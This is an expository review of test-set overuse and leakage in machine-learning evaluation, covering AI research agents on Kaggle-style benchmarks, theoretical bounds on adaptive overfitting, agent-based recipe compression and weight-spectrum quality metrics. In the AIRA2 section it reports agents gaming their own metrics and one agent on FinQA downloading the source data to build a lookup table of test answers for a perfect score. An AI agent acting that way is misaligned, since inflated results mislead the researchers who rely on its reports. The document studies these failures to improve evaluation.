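An AI research agent is a language-model system that writes, trains and compares machine-learning models by itself. It uses the scores of earlier programs to write new ones, and can do this for days. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied such agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from a benchmark called MLE-bench. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU. It scored its own programs, usually by cross-validation on the training data, and submitted the one with the best validation score. The researchers then checked whether the submission would have won a medal against the human competitors.

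The agents never saw the test scores, so their medal rates were fair. The leakage affected the validation scores, which guided the search. With AIDE, an agent that always tries to improve its best program so far, validation results kept rising over the 24 hours, while test results levelled off and even fell slightly.

Toledo and colleagues used test scores to choose which of an agent's programs to submit. This would have raised medal rates, which started between roughly 40% and 47%, by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. In a second comparison, they also used test scores to guide the search. The total gain was 9.4 points for an agent using tree search and 12.4 for one using an evolutionary method, no more than these agents had gained from the final choice alone. For two greedy agents, which always build on the best program so far, the total gains were 15.0 and 16.6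 points, and the final choice accounted for over 60% of each.

The gain, which Toledo and colleagues interpret as a sign of systematic overfitting, includes the same luck as the Delft gap, because both are the test result of the test winner minus the test result of the validation winner. If an agent had produced a hundred equally good programs, choosing among them by test score would still have won extra medals, although no better choice was possible. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what a better selection method could gain. Toledo and colleagues also found that agents gain about 10 points if they may submit their three best programs and keep the best test result, and this figure is an upper limit for the same reason.

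### Hidden labels in AIRA2

Many of the same researchers then built a new agent, described in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), that controls how programs are scored. In the earlier systems, each program could divide the data in its own way and report its own score. In a competition to predict people's preferences between chatbots, one agent mistakenly compared text labels with numbers, so the scoring function returned a perfect loss of zero for any predictions. A search that ranks programs by such a score will keep a worthless program in first place indefinitely.

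AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, at random, and uses the same division for every program:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the examples and sees their labels.
- A separate program scores each candidate on another 10%, the search set. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
- The last 10%, the validation set, decides which candidate to submit after the search has ended. Neither the agent nor the search process sees any score on it.

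The competition's own test set remains separate and measures the final result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used eight GPUs to test the system on 30 Kaggle competitions. They measured success by percentile rank, the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the agent would have beaten.

| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With the evaluation protocol | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 56.8 | 56.3 |

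Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a gain from the protocol of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, although the averages in their results table give 15.0 and 19.7. Either way, the gain is several times the standard error of about four points. The estimate is also conservative, because the protocol withholds a fifth of the labelled data from training.

They also argue that the decline seen in earlier agents came from inconsistent evaluation and not from memorised data. To test this, they compared choosing the final program by its search score with choosing it by its score on an untouched validation set. If the agent had overfitted the search set, choosing by search score should have led to worse and worse submissions as the search went on. Instead, the test results kept improving, and choosing by validation score was only marginally better.

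There was little decline to explain. Without the protocol, the average fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, well within the error, and the share of runs that won a medal rose by one point. Toledo and colleagues had found only a slight fall for AIDE, and their own agents continued to improve in runs of up to five days. More clearly, scores kept rising with the protocol but stayed roughly level without it.

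The comparison also cannot show which part of the protocol helped, because removing the protocol brings back several problems at once: varying data splits, scoring bugs, agents that game their own metric, and the use of one score for both searching and final selection. Varying splits alone could matter a great deal. Suppose two networks are each right about 95% of the time, and on 200 of 10,000 images only one of them is right. If both are scored on these images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 0.14 points. If each is scored on its own 10,000 images, it is 0.31 points, because one network may get an easier set.

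A search that keeps whichever program had the luckiest split is selecting on noise, which is how leakage through selection works, so "noise" and "overfitting" are not really alternatives here. The AIRA2 results are evidence against a search fitting the search set so closely that its choices get worse, but they do not show that the search scores were accurate. In the Delft experiment, the test-tuned networks had inflated scores even though they were just as good as the validation-tuned ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may become a problem once agents have more computing power.

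A later benchmark, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), includes similar safeguards. Six agents using the same language model each worked on 18 research tasks for 100 steps. They saw only validation results, and the framework tested the best program once, at the end. A simple greedy agent improved on the starting programs by an average of 0.192 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the best tree-search agent's 0.193. In the study by Toledo and colleagues, misleading validation scores had hurt greedy agents most. Shared and consistent scoring may have helped the greedy agent in *FML-bench*, but the tasks and the language model were also different. Zou and colleagues also record the absolute difference between each agent's validation and test improvements. This does not measure inflation directly, because it treats a lucky test score the same as a lucky validation score.

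Hiding the test labels does not prevent leakage if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 tasks taken from recent research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code, they found problems with five of the 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data from the internet and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. This is contamination rather than selection, and the researchers found it only by reading the code.

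## Why the damage is usually small

The boosting attack can raise a worthless classifier's measured test accuracy ten points above chance. Yet researchers who looked for leakage on fresh test sets, or caused it on purpose, mostly found an effect of between a tenth of a point and a few points. Loose worst-case bounds explain part of the difference. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, observe that these bounds often do not even beat splitting the data and using each part once. But the attack works, so something about real models, tasks or developers must prevent the same effect from happening by accident.

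### Models that make the same mistakes

The union bound overstates the risk of a misleading test score when networks make overlapping mistakes. It adds up the models' failure probabilities as though no two could fail on the same test set, but such networks tend to fail together. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this overlap for 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected for models with the same accuracies but independent errors.

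Mania and colleagues used this agreement to tighten the union bound. With 50,000 images, an accuracy of 75.6% and a 5% chance of failure, the ordinary bound guarantees scores to within one point for 257,397 models fixed in advance. At 85% agreement, the new bound covers about four times as many. This is a modest gain, because slightly widening the one-point limit would also let the ordinary bound cover many more models. For the original 257,397 models, the new bound shrinks the limit by only about 5%.

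Similarity between the models does more to reduce average inflation. If 100 equally good models with this accuracy made independent errors, the best of them would score about 0.48 points too high. If every pair agreed on 85% of the images, the inflation would be about 0.31 points. Luck shared by all the models raises or lowers every score together, so picking the best model doesn't select for it.

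Models from a single search also make similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, Mania and colleagues ran an automatic architecture search that used earlier results to choose what to try next. Its 20 highest-scoring networks agreed on 97.6% of the images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. The new bound allowed twelve times as many models as the ordinary one.

A stronger assumption produces a much larger gain. If every model gets a certain share of easy images right, and the models make independent mistakes on the rest, the ImageNet test set could support about 100 million models at one-point precision. The data fit this assumption only roughly. All 66 models failed on 4.7% of the images, which would almost never happen if their mistakes on hard images were independent. Mania and colleagues expect the true number of supported models to be even higher, because independent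 mistakes are the worst case for a union bound. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* objects that the assumption is hard to verify.

None of this protects against models that disagree, such as the random lists in the boosting attack, which agree on only half the examples. For adaptive choices, the guarantee also requires similarity among all the models a developer might have built in response to other scores, but researchers can measure similarity only among the models that were built.

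### Many possible answers

ImageNet's 1,000 classes make lucky guessing harder. On 50,000 examples with two equally common classes, the accuracy of a list of random guesses has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 classes, each guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the standard deviation falls to 0.014 points. An attacker who combines many such lists therefore has much less chance variation to exploit.

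Feldman and colleagues proved that with m classes and n test examples, an attacker who makes k queries can raise a score above chance by at most a constant times √(k log n / (nm)). The number of queries needed for a given inflation is therefore proportional to m. The formula holds only up to roughly n/m queries, which is 50 for ImageNet. Beyond that, the bound allows about one more correct example per query, ignoring logarithms. The practical attack in the paper is weaker than the bound permits, since the number of queries it needs grows with the square of m.

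The proof assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels beforehand, but anyone working on ImageNet has a good classifier to start from. Feldman and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a ResNet-50 with 75.1% accuracy and 5,200 queries:

- When the attack used the network's predicted probabilities as a starting point, accuracy on the test set rose by 0.42 points.
- When it also left the 40,000 most confident predictions alone and attacked only the other 10,000, the gain was 1.44 points.
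- When it also chose only between the network's two most likely answers for each image, the gain was 3.0 points.

With two equally common classes and no prior knowledge, the boosting attack would gain about ten points from the same number of queries on a test set of this size. Having many classes therefore still helps, but a good model weakens this protection by narrowing most images to a few plausible labels. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the hard examples in n and only the plausible labels in m. They also doubt that a well-intentioned developer would carry out such an elaborate attack by accident. Two-class tasks such as RTE get no protection from the number of classes.

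### Analysts who forget

Developers may also use old scores less efficiently than an attacker would. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) represents everything an analyst has learned as a list of numbers, called the state. Each new score updates the state, and the state determines which model the analyst tries next. An attacker's state can hold every past score exactly.

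An analyst with a recency bias gradually forgets. If two such analysts start from different states and then receive the same score, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ times what it was, where λ is less than 1. Eventually the trace of an old score becomes smaller than Δ, the smallest difference the analyst can register, and the score no longer affects any decision. In the simplest case, with one score per round that enters the state at full strength, the number of recent scores that still matter is about

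K = ln( 1 / ((1 − λ)λΔ) ) / ln(1/λ).

With Δ = 0.01, K is about 9 for λ = 0.5 and 67 for λ = 0.9. After t tests, the inflation is at most on the order of √(K log t / n), ignoring other logarithmic factors, so the number of tests again appears only inside a logarithm.

An analyst with an anchoring bias relies on early scores and responds less and less to later ones. Gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a network's weights, behaves like this when its steps shrink over time. The guarantee for such analysts is of order (K log t)^(1/4)/√n, but it requires adding noise to the scores, which ordinary benchmarks do not do.

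Both guarantees fail if the analyst's memory is infinitely precise, because the analyst could then store old scores in later and later decimal places and never lose them. Zrnic and Hardt consider imprecise memory realistic, because people usually look at only the first few digits of a result. More worrying for public benchmarks, they also show that an analyst who sees only the last few models and their scores can still be fully adaptive, because the models can carry older information, as copied recipes and architectures do. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* calls the idea that researchers have short memories interesting but "ultimately untestable".

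### Counting the bits in a recipe

Another approach ignores the history of the search and counts how much information it takes to specify the final model. Suppose that before anyone collects the test set, somebody fixes a set M of possible messages and a rule that turns each message into a model. There are then at most |M| models, all fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply with |M| in place of k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test score of every one of these models is within

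√( ln(2|M|/δ) / (2n) )

of its population accuracy. The developer may run a million adaptive experiments. As long as some message in M specifies the model that comes out of them, the limit still applies to it.

For example, a developer might choose one of 256 architectures, which takes 8 bits to specify. The learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs each have 16 possible values, or 4 bits each, and there are 256 ways of distorting the training images, which take another 8 bits. The whole recipe takes 32 bits, so M contains 2³², or about 4.3 billion, messages. With 10,000 test images and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the inflation is at most 3.6 points. The earlier bound for adaptive choices in effect counts the bits needed to record every score the developer saw. Thirty exact scores take about 399 bits, so that bound allowed 11.8 points.

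| Length of message (bits) | Limit with 10,000 test images (points) | Limit with 50,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Listing the network's weights would make the message too long to be useful, since a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. The message can give the training recipe instead if anyone who follows it with a new random seed gets an equally good network. If the developer kept the best of 10,000 seeds and the result depends on that seed, the message must also include the seed, which adds about 13 bits and raises the limit from 3.6 to 4.2 points.

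### A referee who slept through the research

A short message is enough only for a reader who knows the field, and that knowledge may itself come from the test set. "Use batch normalization" is three words long, but this technique for rescaling a network's internal signals may have become popular because it raised scores on benchmarks such as ImageNet. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang imagine a referee who, like the man in the story, has been asleep for years. The referee knows everything that humanity knew when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. A model's description length is the smallest number of bits this referee would need to reproduce the result.

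For ImageNet, the referee fell asleep in 2012. An instruction such as "train with momentum 0.9" is acceptable, because researchers already knew this way of smoothing weight updates. Batch normalization came later, so the description has to spell out its formula. Arora and Zhang draw the formula as a graph with 12 nodes and encode the graph in about 100 bits. The sequence of layers in ResNet-152, a 152-layer relative of ResNet-50, takes another 86. They count English text in two ways:

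- one bit per character, based on estimates of how predictable English is;
- ten bits per word, assuming a vocabulary of 875 words like the simplified English of aircraft maintenance manuals.

They also consider two starting points. The referee may be allowed to know AlexNet's methods, because its developers submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began and had worked on data from 2010. Otherwise, the description must include those methods too. The table shows the range across these choices. An error here means that the correct class was not among the network's five most likely answers.

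| Network | Reported error (%) | Description length (bits) | Upper limit on population error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49 | 426 to 1,032 | 7.39 to 9.49 |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29 | 362 to 980 | 8.08 to 10.35 |

The inflation is thus at most about 2.8 to 5.1 points, however many experiments the field ran on these images. These limits are tighter than the general formula gives, because the calculation accounts for the low error rates. They are still too loose to show that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, since the two reported errors differ by only 0.8 points. The bit counts are also partly guesswork, because Arora and Zhang did not build the 875-word language and left a precise estimate for technical English to later work.

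### Agents in the referee's place

Human experts can't forget what they have learned since 2012, but a language-model agent can begin a task with no memory of the previous one. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this to test the description-length argument in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They gave three roles to separate instances of Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic.

1. An explorer trained model after model, for up to several hundred rounds, and saw each one's validation score but not the validation examples.
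2. Whenever the explorer set a new record, a compressor read its logs and code and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words. It also wrote a version of up to 64 tokens.
3. A reproducer received only this message and the training data, and trained a model without any search of its own.

The eight datasets covered predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of sentences (SST-2), classifying images (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), generating images, modelling text (WikiText-103), and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Bertran and colleagues kept a separate holdout set for each, and the explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight. AIRA2's agents had similarly shown little overfitting when they saw scores but no labels.

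With 32-token messages, the reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 record-setting checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues attribute them to details missing from the short messages, but the 64-token messages produced the same number of failures on the same datasets. For the text model, whose recipe had about 30 non-default choices, performance held up with 16-token messages but dropped sharply with 8-token messages.

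However, a reproducer counted as matching the explorer if its score was no more than 5% worse in relative terms. If the explorer reached 94%, a reproducer passed with 89.5%. That tolerance is many times larger than the inflation of about a tenth of a point in the Delft experiment on CIFAR-10, so the test cannot detect ordinary leakage. On some datasets, a reproducer can also pass with little help from the message. Reproducers with an empty message averaged 91.1% on SST-2, where the best model in a related run scored 94.3%, so they would probably have passed. The gene-expression data provide a better test because an empty message produced a score of only 61.8%, while the best model in the related run reached 74.9%. All four 32-token messages passed on that dataset.

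The formal bound applies only to the reproducer's model, because only that model depends on the validation data solely through the message. Even there the bound is weak, since a 32-token message with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry about 550 bits, which allows an inflation of about 20 points on CIFAR-10's 5,000 validation images. The compressor's shorthand uses only a small fraction of the possible messages, so the true description length is probably much lower, but how to measure it is an open question. The reproducer's similar result only suggests that the explorer's own score is sound.

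### One bit per test

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorer only one bit of feedback after each test, indicating whether its model had beaten the previous best. The original Ladder also reports a rounded score when the record changes. On the holdout data for all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those given full scores.

Here the bound covers the explorer's own model. Bertran and colleagues fixed a budget of 50 tests and seven records before the search began. The first test always sets a record, and the other six records can fall on any of the remaining 49 tests, so there are about 14 million possible histories, or just under 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the inflation is at most 4.7 points, compared with about 21 if the explorer had seen 50 exact scores. A tighter inequality for high accuracies lowers the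 bound further. The final CIFAR-10 model scored 93.9%, and the method guarantees a population accuracy between 91.4% and 95.9%. Across the five classification datasets, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points, always less than the bound.

One bit of feedback may have been enough because the improvements were large. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents often chose between quite different strategies, whose effects are visible even without exact scores. Most training runs also had to finish within ten minutes, which left the agents far from the best known results on ImageNet. The experiment does not show whether one-bit feedback would work as well for developers competing over tenths of a point.

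### When agents trained on the validation data

If a model scores well only because it fits particular validation examples, a short message should not be enough to pass on that advantage. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. For several tasks they also made overfitting easier, for example by cutting CIFAR-10's validation set to 200 images and corrupting 10% of the labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token messages failed to match the explorer at each of those 38, and at 6 of the other 64.

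The perfect detection rate follows almost automatically from the thresholds. A reproducer that never sees the validation examples should score about as well on them as on the holdout set. If the explorer's validation score is more than 10% better than its holdout score, an equally good reproducer will fall short of that validation score by more than the 5% allowed. The agents had trained directly on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than leakage through selection. Bertran and colleagues say that they did not aim to model every subtle form of benchmark overuse. The experiment shows that failure to reproduce a result can expose gross cheating, but not that it would expose a lucky score selected from thirty networks that never trained on the validation examples.

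Unlike Arora and Zhang's referee, the reproducers also knew about the last decade of research. One word in a message is enough to request batch normalization because Claude already knows what it is, and Claude's knowledge includes whatever the field learned from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. The holdout data cannot reveal this leakage because they come from the same public evaluation sets as the validation data, so years of selection would have inflated both scores alike. Bertran and colleagues also consider whether the language model memorised validation examples. They argue against this because the explorers needed many rounds to improve and very short messages led to worse models, but they do not consider the matter settled. The synthetic gene-expression data avoid both problems, and they propose testing the idea on other datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

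## Judging a model from its weights alone

All the safeguards discussed so far use labelled examples. Charles Martin's tool WeightWatcher scores a trained network from its weights alone, without any examples. If its scores ranked networks reliably, a developer could tune a model without using the test set.

### From a weight matrix to alpha

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, the matrix W, whose longer side is N and shorter side is M. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) used WeightWatcher to analyse each network as follows.

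1. Form the correlation matrix X = WᵀW / N. Each of its M × M entries measures how closely two columns of W resemble each other.
2. Compute the M eigenvalues of X. Each one measures how strongly the layer amplifies signals along one direction. A few very large eigenvalues mean that many weights have become coordinated.
3. Fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues. Above some cut-off x_min, the density of eigenvalues of size λ should be roughly proportional to λ^(−α), where the exponent α (alpha) describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. The tool tries many cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the closest fit.
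4. Repeat this for every layer, and combine the exponents into one number.

A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, contains one such matrix for each position in its filters, so a layer with 3 × 3 filters has nine.

There are two common ways to combine the exponents of L layers. Average alpha is their plain mean, and weighted alpha multiplies each exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue first:

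average alpha = (1/L) Σ α_l

weighted alpha = (1/L) Σ α_l log₁₀ λ_max,l

Suppose a network has two layers with exponents of 3 and 4 and largest eigenvalues of 100 and 10. Its average alpha is 3.5, and its weighted alpha is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/2 = 5. Doubling all the weights multiplies every eigenvalue by four, which leaves average alpha unchanged but raises weighted alpha to about 7.1. A lower value of either metric should indicate a better network.

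The usual way to estimate the exponent is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed eigenvalues most probable. For n values at or above the cut-off, the formula is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

For the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with a cut-off of 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.10, 1.61 and 2.30. They add up to 5.70, so α = 1 + 5/5.70, or about 1.88. Five values are far too few for a real fit. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.4 here, and the choice of cut-off matters just as much. Raising the cut-off to 2 drops the smallest value and changes the estimate to 2.36.

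*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) gives about 50 eigenvalues as the minimum for a stable estimate. The final layer of a ten-class classifier has only ten, which is too few. In a typical trained network, the estimate still varied between 1.47 and 1.87 depending on the threshold.

A small exponent means a heavy tail, in which very large eigenvalues are fairly common. If the power law holds without an upper limit, the share of tail eigenvalues more than ten times the cut-off is 10^(1−α). That is 10% for α = 2 and 0.1% for α = 4.

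### Why heavier tails might mean better networks

Before training, the weights are random numbers. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. For a square matrix whose weights have a variance of 1, hardly any eigenvalue exceeds 4. During training, the weights become correlated because they pick up regularities in the data. At first, a few eigenvalues move past the edge, and in well-trained networks a long tail eventually replaces the sharp edge.

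Martin and the statistician Michael Mahoney call their account of this process heavy-tailed self-regularization. Regularization is anything that keeps a network from fitting accidents of its training data, and "self" is there because, in their view, training does this without an explicit penalty. They propose that a layer with a heavy tail has captured correlations at many scales, from neighbouring pixels to whole objects, and should therefore do better on new data.

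Loftus trained the same small network on MNIST twice, once with the real labels and once with shuffled ones. Both versions labelled more than 99% of the training images correctly, so training accuracy could not distinguish them, but their test accuracies were 98.3% and 9.9%. Their weights also differed. In the first layer, the exponent fell from 6.5 before training to 2.1 with real labels and 3.5 with shuffled ones. With real labels, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay beyond the random edge, compared with 76% with shuffled labels. A network that learns ten classes needs only a few strong directions, whereas one that memorises unrelated answers changes its weights in many directions.

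The theory sorts layers by their exponents. When the exponent is above 6, the power law fits poorly and the layer has probably learned little. Between 2 and 6, a lower exponent is better. Martin and Hinrichs (2025) report in *SETOL* that 80% to 90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks fall in this range, and that the best public networks rarely have layers below 2. They interpret an exponent below 2 as a sign that the layer may have overfitted.

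These ranges come from an analogy with random matrices whose individual entries are heavy-tailed. Mathematicians know how the eigenvalues of such matrices behave, and the theory matches a trained layer to those with a similar spectrum. The entries of trained layers are not heavy-tailed themselves, and Martin and Hinrichs warn that the analogy sometimes fails.

SETOL, short for Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning, is their attempt to derive alpha and weighted alpha from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that deals with systems of very many parts. It adapts an older model in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher is a layer of a real trained network, and the students are all the layers with a similar distribution of eigenvalues. The quality of the teacher layer is its average overlap with these students. For very wide layers, Martin and Hinrichs express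 this average as a sum over the layer's largest eigenvalues. The derivation relies on two assumptions:

- The parts of the layer that help on new data lie in the directions of the tail eigenvalues, so those directions alone would reproduce the network's test error.
- The tail eigenvalues multiply to 1, as 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4 do.

Martin and Hinrichs propose that a layer has learned ideally when its tail eigenvalues multiply to 1 and its exponent is 2. They report that the two conditions agree closely in a three-layer test network and in large pretrained ones. This supports the theory only indirectly, because both conditions are properties of the same eigenvalues, and their agreement does not show how accurate a network is. To derive alpha from the general formula, they also have to choose a function that describes the tail and make approximations that they justify by experience. In arguing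 that 2 is critical, they mistakenly put the threshold for a power law's infinite variance at 2. The variance is infinite for exponents below 3, and the mean becomes infinite at 2.

### Hundreds of pretrained networks

The older alternatives to alpha are norms, which measure how large the weights are. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights in a layer, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a signal. Statistical learning theory uses products of the layers' norms to calculate an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Small norms prevent a network from reacting sharply to small changes in its input, so one would expect networks with smaller norms to be better.

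Martin and colleagues computed norms and weighted alpha for public image classifiers and compared these metrics with published test accuracies. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the metric and accuracy rise together minus the share in which they move in opposite directions. A value of −1 means the network with the lower metric is always more accurate.

| Series | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
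|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet (5 networks) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-1K (19 networks) | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet (4 networks) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The 19 ResNets form 171 pairs. Weighted alpha ranks about 9 of these wrongly, and each norm ranks about 18 wrongly. The perfect scores in the smaller series are less impressive than they look, because the five ResNets get more accurate as they get deeper, so counting their layers would rank them just as well.

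Comparing GPT with GPT2-small shows where norms fail. Both are early OpenAI language models with the same architecture, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better data. The average log spectral norm is 1.72 for GPT and 2.54 for GPT2-small, which wrongly makes GPT look better. Many of GPT's layers have unusually small norms, which Martin and colleagues call scale collapse. Average alpha ranks the pair correctly. Many of GPT's layers have exponents above 6, some as high as 12, while all of GPT2-small's are at or below 6.

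The other case is a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 before and after compression. Compression lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%. Average alpha correctly ranks the original as better, while the spectral norm ranks the compressed version higher. But the accuracy difference is 43 test images, so it could partly be luck. The original also had two layers with exponents well above 6, and the compressed version had none.

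Weighted alpha also ranks the GPT pair wrongly, with 7.01 for the worse model and 9.62 for the better one, because it includes the scale of the weights. But on three larger versions of GPT2, weighted alpha falls steadily with size, from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17, while average alpha hardly distinguishes them, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81. Martin and colleagues recommend weighted alpha for comparing well-trained networks and average alpha for telling well-trained networks from badly trained ones, so a user has to know roughly how good the networks are before choosing a metric.

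The broadest analysis covered more than 400 networks, but its summary includes only 108. The summary is limited to architectures that had at least five networks and for which the metrics were positively correlated with test error. It therefore can't show how often the metrics work, because it leaves out architectures where the correlation was negative.

### Language models

*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on models that process text. The researchers trained 360 transformers, the standard type of language model, on a translation task while varying the amount of data, the model size and the training settings. They also examined 51 pretrained models from eight families, including BERT and GPT2. They compared 28 metrics, some of which need training data.

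Yang and colleagues objected that most earlier research had tried to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a model's training error and its test error. A model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error. For example, a model with a training error of 1% and a gap of six points has a test error of 7%, while a model with a training error of 6% and a gap of two points has a test error of 8%. The distinction is unimportant when training error is almost zero, as it often is for image classifiers but rarely is for large language models. Yang and colleagues found that metrics based on established theory predicted the gap well, but that none of them predicted test error satisfactorily. Some tended to rank the models in the opposite order.

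Metrics based on the shape of the spectrum, such as alpha, were consistently better at predicting test error than metrics based on the size of the weights. For models with poor training settings, Yang and colleagues got more stable results by fitting a curve that follows a power law at first and then falls off exponentially than by fitting a pure power law. They accept that no metric computed without data can always track test error, and expect such metrics to work only within certain classes of models, such as models saved at successive stages of one training run.

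### Rankings that reverse

Wider tests of generalization measures found none that was reliably best. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) compared more than 40 in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. According to Loftus's summary, no measure was best for every kind of change to a network. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) criticised such comparisons for averaging over many conditions, which can hide the cases where a measure fails. They wanted to judge measures by how well they keep working as conditions change.

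*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) reports an example of such hidden failures. Participants in the contest, held at NeurIPS 2020, had to predict how well networks would do on new data. The contest's roughly 150 public networks included one set trained on CIFAR-10 and another on photographs of house numbers. Within each set, the organisers grouped networks of equal depth that differed mainly in training settings, such as batch size and weight decay.

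In every group of networks of equal depth, a lower average alpha went with a higher test accuracy. Ranking by alpha put an average of about 71% of pairs in the correct order in the CIFAR-10 groups and 82% in the house-number groups, compared with 50% for guessing. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled all the house-number networks, a higher alpha went with a higher accuracy.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose two shallow networks have alphas of 3.0 and 3.5 and accuracies of 90% and 88%, and two deep ones have alphas of 4.0 and 4.5 and accuracies of 95% and 93%. At each depth, the network with the lower alpha is more accurate. But a developer who ranks all four by alpha would put both shallow networks ahead of the more accurate deep ones.

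The spectral norm had the opposite problem. Within the groups, networks with larger norms tended to be more accurate, contrary to what learning theory suggests, and only the pooled house-number networks showed the expected trend. Martin and Mahoney conclude that norms capture large changes in architecture and alpha captures finer changes in training. They say weighted alpha, which combines the two, resolves the paradox. It did remove the reversal among the house-number networks, but in the CIFAR-10 groups it ranked only about 45% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

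The good results for average alpha at fixed depth are the best evidence that it could help with tuning. They need confirmation on other networks, though, because Martin and Mahoney introduced average alpha as a quality metric after a preliminary look at the same networks, which is a form of selection.

### Noisy labels and hyperparameters

Loftus tested separately whether spectra can detect bad data and whether they can detect bad settings. In the first experiment, he replaced between 0% and 100% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, using 21 noise levels, and trained three networks at each level. He then predicted the test accuracy at each level from a straight line fitted to the other 20. He measured success by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the prediction accounts for.

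The second experiment used clean labels. Loftus trained networks with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, again with three seeds per combination.

| Metric | R² with varying label noise | R² with varying hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Norm of all weights together | 0.044 | 0.219 |
| Largest spectral norm | below 0 | 0.103 |

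Alpha predicted the effect of label noise almost perfectly, and far better than any norm. When only the hyperparameters varied, it did slightly worse than a measure of the size of all the weights. An R² of 0.167 reduces the typical prediction error by only 9% compared with always guessing the average accuracy. The narrow range of test accuracies in this experiment (91.1% to 98.6%) doesn't explain the failure, because Loftus got a similar negative result on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

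His explanation is that label noise changes what a network has to learn. The network must memorise each random label separately, which spreads the changes to its weights over many directions and makes the spectrum's tail lighter. Networks trained on clean labels all learn the same pattern whatever their settings, which affect the size of the weights more than the shape of the spectrum.

Alpha did better in the contest, perhaps because the two studies were designed differently. Loftus varied width and depth together with the training settings, and in the contest, pooling networks of different depths reversed the trend. A developer who keeps the architecture fixed might therefore get better results from alpha than Loftus did. Loftus also measured one layer instead of averaging over all of them, and always fitted the top 10% of eigenvalues instead of searching for the best cut-off.

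To replace a test set in tuning, a measure must rank networks that have different hyperparameters but the same training data. Martin and colleagues explicitly excluded hyperparameter optimisation from their aims. Detecting noisy labels is useful in its own right. Loftus calibrated a detector on artificial noise, and it estimated the real error rate in one set of human labels, about 9%, to within three percentage points. But all the candidates in a tuning run have the same label noise, so detecting it does not help to choose between them.

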